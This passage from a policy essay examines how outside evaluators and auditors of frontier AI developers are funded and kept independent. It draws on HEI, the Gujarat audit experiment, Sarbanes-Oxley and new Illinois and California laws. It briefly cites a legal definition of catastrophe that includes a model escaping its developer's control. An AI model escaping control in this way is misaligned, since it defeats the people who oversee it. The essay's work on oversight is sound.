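Krewski's team first compared a sample of the records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the original calculations. It found some errors, but correcting them barely changed the results, which were 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the Cancer Society study. The team then tried different statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out. The link between particles and deaths mostly remained. It was stronger among people with less education, and it weakened in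 the Cancer Society data when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant.

HEI published the reanalysis in 2000. It upheld the case for stricter rules on exhaust, and the carmakers who had helped to pay for it went on funding HEI afterwards. It also raised a complication about sulphur dioxide that was unwelcome to the EPA. A year earlier, an HEI panel had disappointed regulators by concluding that the main study of railway workers was a poor basis for calculating how much lung cancer diesel exhaust causes.

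The most useful part of this episode for AI evaluators is how confidential data was handled. A reviewer accepted by both sides saw the records and published its methods and estimates, while the participants' identities stayed private. METR did something similar in its Frontier Risk Report, but the companies kept more control. Krewski's team had the complete data and about three years to work, in which time a frontier developer would replace its models several times.

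HEI did not end the dispute. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data from the same two studies. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its use of studies whose underlying data were not public, and a court struck down the final rule in 2021. The epidemiologist James Enstrom published his own analysis of an early part of the Cancer Society data in 2017 and found no significant effect. The original study's researchers, with Krewski, replied that he had used too little of the evidence. Sponsors who have agreed on a referee in advance may accept its decision, but politicians and researchers outside the agreement have not committed to do so.

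### The public share shrinks

Equal funding from the EPA and industry protects the Health Effects Institute (HEI) only while both contribute their halves. According to HEI's accounts, the EPA's grants for the institute's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the following year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined total therefore fell from 45% to 30%.

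Some of the fall may be due to timing between five-year grants, but the new grant is also smaller. In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million for five years, 40% less before inflation than the $25 million for 2015 to 2020 reported in EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In the year to June 2025, the EPA's separate contracts with HEI for research on oil and gas more than doubled to $5.1 million. HEI therefore received slightly more from the EPA in total than in the year before, but the money for energy research cannot restore the balance in the programme that studies cars.

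The new grant came from the EPA's air office, which also writes air pollution rules. By then, the agency's research office, which had published the 2019 account of the partnership, was facing closure, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office*. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) approved a bill that would cut the EPA's whole budget by a further 20%.

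There is no sign that any of this has changed HEI's findings, but if the trend continues, critics will find it easier to call HEI a carmakers' institute. HEI could probably survive the loss of any one of its 19 vehicle and engine maker sponsors, but the EPA would be harder to replace.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

HEI's record is encouraging, but there is no control group to show what its researchers would have reported if the carmakers had paid them directly. The Gujarat audit experiment offers a better comparison.

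In 1996 Gujarat's High Court created a system of environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI evaluator's policy. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

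Even so, the system worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($510) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees, so some audit firms must have skipped measurements. Auditors with a reputation for leniency attracted customers, and the reports were so unreliable that the regulator mostly filed them without using them.

The four economists worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they assigned about half of the factories at random to a new scheme, and left the rest to choose and pay their own auditors. The scheme made four changes:

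- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that firm.
- A central pool, for which the researchers had raised the money, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

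### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings showed a factory within the legal limit when the re-check found it was over. Auditors under the new scheme were 80% less likely to file such a reading. The old system's readings were also suspiciously clustered. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks at the same factories.

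Duflo and colleagues found that firms working under both systems at once reported more truthfully on the factories they had been assigned than on those that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. This should worry anyone who relies on an evaluator's good character.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution in the new scheme was also lower, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a fall of 28%. The worst polluters cut most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories.

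A second experiment, on the regulator's own inspections, gave a weaker result. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that extra visits roughly doubled the number of inspections. Officials issued many more warnings but few more serious penalties, and in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. More scrutiny apparently does little if firms don't expect to be penalized.

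The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes to the audit scheme, because the economists introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. A higher fee alone would have left factories free to pay the auditor extra for a good report. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have wanted to be hired again. Random assignment at the old price would have paid independent auditors too little to take the readings. The economists have some evidence that pay for accuracy helped separately in the second year, but it comes from comparisons outside the random design.

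Central payment is therefore unproven as a remedy by itself. People who cite the Gujarat experiment to support pooled funding for AI evaluators are relying on the result of a package that also included random assignment of auditors, surprise re-checks and a regulator able to close a factory.

In 2015 the regulator reformed the audit system across the state. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, and factories pay a fixed price.

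### How far the result reaches AI developers

Duflo and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other industries. They also thought it applied less to Gujarat's largest factories, whose auditors were mostly big nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. METR could reasonably argue that it is more like those institutions than like a cut-price audit firm.

AI also has far fewer qualified evaluators than Gujarat had auditors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat, so a factory could not easily predict which one it would be randomly assigned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, acknowledges in its report on outside assessment that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. If evaluators were drawn at random from a pool of only three, a developer could keep on good terms with all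 of them.

Re-checks would be harder to copy for AI models. Two technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, within a well-understood margin. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test on an AI model may require a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, and that even then, results vary between runs. A second team could still rerun eight of Harrow's 40 hacking tasks to see whether it got a similar score, but it could not re-check the director's choice of "limited" over "substantial".

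Paying testers more when a re-check agrees with their results could do harm. An unusually skilled tester may get a model to do something that the checkers cannot reproduce in a week. Under Gujarat's bonus formula, that tester would look inaccurate and earn less, and would learn to stick to tests whose results others can reproduce. An AI scheme would do better to use re-checks to catch fabricated work, such as reports of tests that were never run.

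Most importantly, the law required factories in Gujarat to admit an auditor and submit an audit. A factory that did not submit one could in principle be closed, though about three in ten did not, usually because they said the rule did not cover them. An AI developer outside the EU can mostly refuse outside evaluation, and even the EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose their own evaluators.

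### Proposals for an AI assessment fund

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie published a plan in Tech Policy Press that would copy the payment part of Gujarat's scheme. Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund in proportion to their investment, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would also set standards for assessors, rotate those who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

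They suggest 0.05% of a company's capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. That is roughly what a large listed company pays its financial auditor, and even the lower figure is more than METR spent in 2024.

Capital expenditure is an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers records much of the cost as an operating expense, so it would pay less for the same training run than Google, which builds its own data centres. The EU has a similar problem with the annual fee it charges very large online platforms for their supervision. The law caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform that loses money pays nothing however many users it has. After Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, an EU court ruled in September 2025 that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act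 to set the method for calculating it, but kept the charges in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. A charge on the computing used for training, whether owned or rented, would be fairer to developers and harder to avoid.

The Frontier Model Forum already has a shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cite that arrangement as a precedent for keeping companies at a distance. The fund gives research grants, for example to improve methods of testing models for dangerous abilities, but it does not send an assessor to a particular company before a release. Expanding it, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, would therefore give it a new and much less comfortable job. The companies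 could also replace an administrator they had hired, so the fund's founding rules would need to protect the administrator's independence.

In an open letter published in September 2026, evaluators asked for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report. A fund of this kind is one way to provide it.

### What one developer's withdrawal costs

Suppose Harrow has a budget of $3 million, with $1.8 million from testing and the rest from grants. Under the present arrangement, one developer pays for all the testing. If Harrow publishes the word "substantial" and the developer finds another tester, Harrow loses 60% of its income and has to dismiss about seven of its twelve staff.

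Now suppose that five developers pay $40 million a year into a fund, which pays Harrow the same $1.8 million. The annoyed developer, which contributed $12 million of that $40 million, leaves. If the fund cuts every payment by 30%, Harrow loses $540,000, or 18% of its budget, and about two jobs. If the fund had a reserve of $12 million, Harrow would lose nothing in the first year.

| What happens | Direct fees from one developer | Voluntary fund with five developers |
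|---|---|---|
| The annoyed developer stops paying | Harrow loses $1.8 million (60% of its budget) | Harrow loses $540,000 (18%) |
| The same, with a $12 million reserve | Not applicable | Harrow loses nothing for a year |
| All the developers stop paying | Harrow loses $1.8 million (60%) | Harrow loses $1.8 million (60%) |

The fund's main advantage is that a developer cannot punish Harrow alone. A direct client can do so quietly by not renewing a contract. A developer that leaves the fund hurts every evaluator in it, including those it likes, and has to explain itself to its competitors and the press. It would need a much stronger grievance than one adjective to do that. Harrow could also have protected itself by finding more clients. With five developers each paying it $360,000, losing one would cost it only 12% of its budget, less than under the fund.

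A compulsory levy would remove even this threat, because the developer could not legally leave. American listed companies cannot opt out of the levy that pays for oversight of their auditors.

### What a fund leaves unsolved

A shared fund moves the power to reward or punish evaluators from developers to whoever runs the fund. If most evaluators came to depend on one fund, its director could harm Harrow more than any client could. This would worsen the concentration of power that already worries people about philanthropy. HEI reduces this danger by having one group select studies, another judge them and a board check the selection. An AI fund would need a similar division, and probably a right of appeal for evaluators it drops.

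The choice of funders matters as much as the choice of director. HEI's two sides would notice different errors, since carmakers would object to exaggerated risks and the EPA to hidden ones. Five AI developers sharing the funding would mostly object to the same things. They compete for customers, but all of them would gain from a narrow list of approved tests, short deadlines and mild language, and each could suggest these at the annual consultation without conspiring. Koivula and Tlaie raise antitrust as a reason for putting a nonprofit in charge. Competition law might discourage the developers from coordinating openly, but it would not stop them from holding the same opinion.

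To copy HEI's shared funding, a fund would need a second group of funders who lose money or votes when an AI model causes harm. Governments are the obvious candidates. Insurers and large business customers might also contribute, since they would bear some of the costs of a failure. HEI's recent accounts show the risk of relying on a government for half of the money, and a reserve or multi-year commitment would be wise whoever contributes.

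No fund can make a developer give an evaluator access, as METR's need for invitations shows. If the fund assigned Harrow to a company that thought Harrow's testers careless or hostile, the company could refuse, or give them only three days of access with the model's safeguards on.

The fund's membership contract could deal with part of this. Developers could promise to give any assigned evaluator an agreed level of access for, say, 20 business days, with a right to reject one evaluator a year on stated security grounds. The fund's annual report would list any company that broke this promise. The company might also have to pay for the assessment that never took place, so that refusing access would not save it money.

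## Audits required by law and the model of financial auditing

A law can stop developers from turning evaluators away, which a fund that pays evaluators cannot do. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind, going further than earlier laws in California and New York.

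California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, and a bill in Congress would require AI audits nationally. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to hire financial auditors since the 1930s. After the Enron scandal, Congress changed the rules to stop those auditors from favouring the clients who pay them, and researchers have studied how well the changes worked.

### What Illinois requires

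The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 before it passed, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a model that large with investors' money, before it has many customers, would have to report serious incidents but would not need an auditor.

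From 1 January 2028 a covered developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the danger. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, after a model has helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human supervision or escaped its developer's control.

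The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties and assesses its internal controls. This mostly means comparing the company's conduct with its own promises. For example, a company might promise in its framework to add safeguards once a model completes 20 of Harrow's 40 hacking tasks. If the model completes 11 and the company adds none, the auditor would correctly report that the company complied. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 20 was a sensible threshold or to rerun the tests.

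The developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not make any payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience working with frontier AI safety experts and must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in its report. The Act does not say whether a sales contract counts as a financial interest, so a firm that also sells the developer a monitoring tool, as Apollo might, could argue that it does not. The Act also does not require a developer to change auditors, and it lets an auditor's staff take jobs with the client.

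The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including the full versions of anything the developer published with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no notes or copies, and keep them confidential. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so an auditor might have to argue for both.

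Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe the kind of information removed and the reason. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. This is a surprising weakness, because the officials who enforce the law initially see no more of the auditor's findings than the public does. The developer must keep the full report, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

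Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the maximum fine under the AI Act would be about fifteen times as high. A large developer could afford to pay the fine instead of admitting an auditor, though it would have to explain its refusal in court.

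### California's rules for auditors

California has started regulating AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations", or IVOs, that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as Apollo does, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and it must report changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

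SB 813 states that no company has to hire an IVO. The main incentive it offers is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer's audit to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law from 2029. They must turn down work if they have a tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that they may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client during the previous 12 months.

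The rule on auditors going to work for their clients became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could write a favorable report and apply to the client soon after.

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved much of the preparation for both laws forward to 2027. It also asked an expert panel whether the state should go further, for example by placing verifiers inside developers' offices, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) reported. The panel's recommendations, published in November, would make the voluntary system compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*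 (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and use. Verifiers would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, instead of letting developers choose. The same article quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will want to work with them again. METR takes no fees, but that does not remove this pressure. Having the state assign auditors would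 address it.

None of this is binding. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue stronger rules. The panel wants the state only to consider having auditors assigned. Developers have more to lose from that idea than from most of the others, so it may be among the first their lobbyists try to remove.

### The federal bill

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to put CAISI into law, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would cover large frontier developers, and its sponsors say it is aimed at the few companies that spend heavily on AI research. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), each developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. A federal official could raise the computing, revenue and spending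 thresholds that determine which companies the law covers.

The bill is stricter than the Illinois law in one respect, because developers' frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements. An auditor could then measure a company against more than its own promises. How much that helps would depend on how demanding the requirements are.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. Congress has not passed it, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not do so before its term ends in early January 2027. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, as long as those rules include audits at least as strict as its own.

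### Verifiers that compete for clients

The nonprofit Fathom has done much to promote the idea behind California's IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, licensed private organisations compete to check whether they do, and developers choose whether to take part. Fathom thinks that private experts can update their tests faster than officials can rewrite a regulation, and that governments lack the staff to do the testing themselves. CAISI's experience gives some support to the second claim.

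Developers would volunteer for certification because it would show customers that someone had checked the product and would help them in court. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises Fathom's proposal for a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken a heightened standard of care. If a patient sued over dangerous advice from a certified chatbot, the court would begin by assuming that the developer had been careful, and her lawyers would have to prove otherwise. Developers would probably value this legal protection more than the certificate's appeal to customers.

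One objection is that verifiers would compete by being lenient. For example, Harrow and a rival might both hold licences. Harrow might refuse to certify a model that can complete 11 of 40 hacking tasks, while the rival certifies it after a shorter test. If the rival's certificate gives the developer the same protection in court as Harrow's would, the developer has no commercial reason to hire Harrow again. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient, because regulators treated their grades alike.

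Defenders can answer that the state would revoke a careless verifier's licence. Revocation should catch fraud and gross negligence, but it will be less useful against a verifier that settles every close call in the client's favour, because each decision will look defensible by itself. Defenders can also argue that insurers and large customers would learn whose certificates to trust. Insurers are a better safeguard than revocation, since they lose money when a certified system causes harm, but they need a record of accidents to learn from, and catastrophes may be too rare to provide one in time.

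SB 813 reduces the problem by giving developers less legal protection for an audit. A California court may take an audit into account but need not defer to it, so a thorough audit is easier to defend than a weak one. A verifier's reputation for strictness therefore has some value to the developer that hires it. However, developers also have less incentive to hire a verifier at all.

### AVERI and its levels of assurance

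Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. Miles Brundage launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop such standards and practices, with $7.5 million already raised. AVERI designs and tests audits, and it campaigns for laws that require them. It endorsed the bill that became the Illinois Act.

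AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. It accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It also accepts gifts from non-executive employees of AI companies, which METR no longer accepts. These donors may want stricter scrutiny of their employers, but an unfavorable audit could reduce the value of any shares they hold. AVERI doesn't sell audits, so it has no audit contracts to lose, but its methods could still shape what every auditor looks for.

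Its main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information. At higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, see more internal evidence and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, which is meant to rule out deception by the company, they check continuously. The scale is useful because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from testing a chatbot for a week to examining the company's records for a year. Illinois doesn't require any particular level, so a developer can comply with the law without telling readers how much confidence its audit deserves.

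In August 2026 AVERI published a pilot that addressed a practical obstacle to audits. Evaluators reveal their questions when they send them to a developer's servers, but developers almost never hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. AVERI, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit OpenMined put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model and encrypted questions from an unused reserve set in a secure enclave. This is a part of a computer whose hardware prevents even the owner from reading the data inside and can confirm which code is running. Both sides approved the code beforehand, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

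The encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%, and the legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust the company to some extent. The model was also small enough to fit on one chip. Even so, the pilot weakens the argument that secrecy makes thorough testing impossible. The public benefited less, because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score.

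AVERI took no payment for the pilot, but free audits could not be the norm if every large developer needed one each year. Asked how to fund audits on that scale, Brundage suggested pooled industry money or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He cited financial auditing as a warning of what could happen if AI auditing drifted into relying on clients' money with weak standards.

### Financial auditing after Enron

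The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for the company, so a dispute over the accounts could have lost the firm both. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing in 2002. A second large fraud, at the telecommunications company WorldCom, was revealed that summer, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

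Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay for their own audits, but a listed company's managers may no longer hire the auditor. An audit committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. Auditors may not sell their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping or designing financial software, though they can give tax advice if the committee approves. The partner in charge must hand over to another after five years. A member of the audit team who wants to become the client's chief executive or chief financial officer must usually wait a year, a stricter rule than California now sets for AI auditors.

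Congress also replaced the profession's self-regulation with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose five members the SEC appoints. The Board registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies fund the Board through a levy based on their market value, and an auditor may not give a clean opinion to a company that is behind on its share. The levy pays the inspectors but not the auditors, so it covers less than the proposed AI assessment fund would.

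### Did the new rules improve audits?

Comparing accounts from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows little by itself about the Act's effect, because the accounting scandals that led to it had also frightened auditors and investors. In 2014, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed a decade of research and found that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have risen, but that researchers could not say with confidence how much of the improvement the Act had caused.

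The best evidence comes from inspections of foreign auditors whose clients list shares in the United States. For years several governments, including China's, kept the Board's inspectors out of their countries. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared the auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so the threat of inspection seems to have improved audits without any change in who paid.

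Inspections probably also drove out weak audit firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act and that they were of lower quality than those that stayed. After switching auditors, their former clients were more likely to receive a warning when one was due. The AI field has so few evaluators that it may not yet be able to withstand similar losses.

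The evidence for rotating partners is weaker. Lennox and two colleagues studied China, which has a similar rule, and found that auditors corrected more errors in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, using the Board's confidential data on American audits, found no sign that quality declined over a partner's five years, and little benefit from bringing in a new partner. Partner rotation also leaves the firm in place. KPMG audited General Electric for more than a century before the company replaced it in 2021.

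Audits still often fall short, although these firms have had more than twenty years to adjust. In 2024 the Board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits inspected, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

Inspections under the Act led to a scandal. KPMG hired people from the Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff then reworked some of the files. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle that case and another over cheating in staff exams. AI evaluators face the same two risks, that staff will move to the companies they evaluate and that test questions will leak.

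### Clients still pay

An independent audit committee reduces managers' influence over the auditor but doesn't end it. Krista Fiolleau and three colleagues followed one large company as it chose a new auditor under the reformed rules. The committee was formally responsible for the choice, but managers dominated the process, and the competing firms stressed how responsive they would be to managers. One company can't show what is typical, but managers have an advantage because they deal with the auditors every week, while committee members meet a few times a year.

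A company can still replace an auditor that displeases it, but it must publicly report the change within four business days, along with any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor must then write a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's report. An AI law could copy this rule with almost no added burden. Illinois does not require such disclosure, so a developer there could drop Harrow after a harsh report, and readers would have to notice the new signature the following year.

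The levy kept individual companies from threatening the Board's income but left the Board exposed to politicians, as Britain's institute and CAISI are. Congress had allowed the Board's members to be dismissed only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down part of that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now remove them at will. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the Board and give its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the plan, but the Board's chair left that July after the SEC's new chairman asked her to.

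### What a legal duty changes for AI

| Question | Listed companies in the US | Illinois, from 2028 | California's laws | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to have an audit? | Yes | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | Yes, if it is a major developer |
| Who hires the auditor? | Independent directors | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | Possibly the state |
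| Who supervises auditors? | A board funded by a levy | No dedicated body | A state agency | The state, through licences |
| Who sees the full findings? | The client, and inspectors on request | The developer | The client | The developer and the regulators |

A law like Illinois's requires a developer to accept some auditor, though it can still refuse any particular one. This is still a real change, because few firms are qualified and a company that can't find a willing one breaks the law. If Harrow insisted on seeing certain records, the developer would have to decide whether to agree or look for a replacement before the deadline, whereas under voluntary testing it could have cancelled the visit.

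The scarcity may not last, because compulsory audits will attract large accounting firms, which already have many trained staff and know how to check a company's compliance with its own procedures. California exempts licensed accountants from some of its new rules on independence and reporting because another state board already regulates them. Developers could satisfy the law but learn very little about their systems if they chose a familiar firm with a standard checklist over a specialist who might try to break the model.

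Illinois auditors would also have trouble proving that a company had held something back. Their reports must describe the information they reviewed, so an auditor could record that it had seen only summaries of the monitoring logs. But the developer redacts the report before the state sees it. The Act forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which seems to cover what they tell an auditor, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor who was never told about a failed safeguard also may not know to ask about it.

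The law does little to protect the auditor's own staff. Illinois protects employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they report a danger to the authorities, but it doesn't clearly extend that protection to the auditor's employees. California's panel would also protect contractors and former employees. That would help someone in Tomek Korbak's position more than someone in Harrow's, unless lawmakers made clear that an outside auditor counts as a contractor.

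California's proposals would close several of these gaps, above all by giving regulators the unredacted findings. Having state officials choose the developer's auditor would go further than Sarbanes-Oxley did, and assigning auditors was one part of the package that reduced false reports in Gujarat. State assignment would also let officials favour some evaluators, so they would need published rules for choosing auditors and a way for developers to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest.

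Timing could matter as much as any of these details. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Wiblin argues that AI systems could begin doing nearly all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027. If that is right, the most dangerous period may begin before any Illinois auditor has signed a report. Until 2028, American developers will mostly continue to admit outsiders under contracts like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in the autumn.
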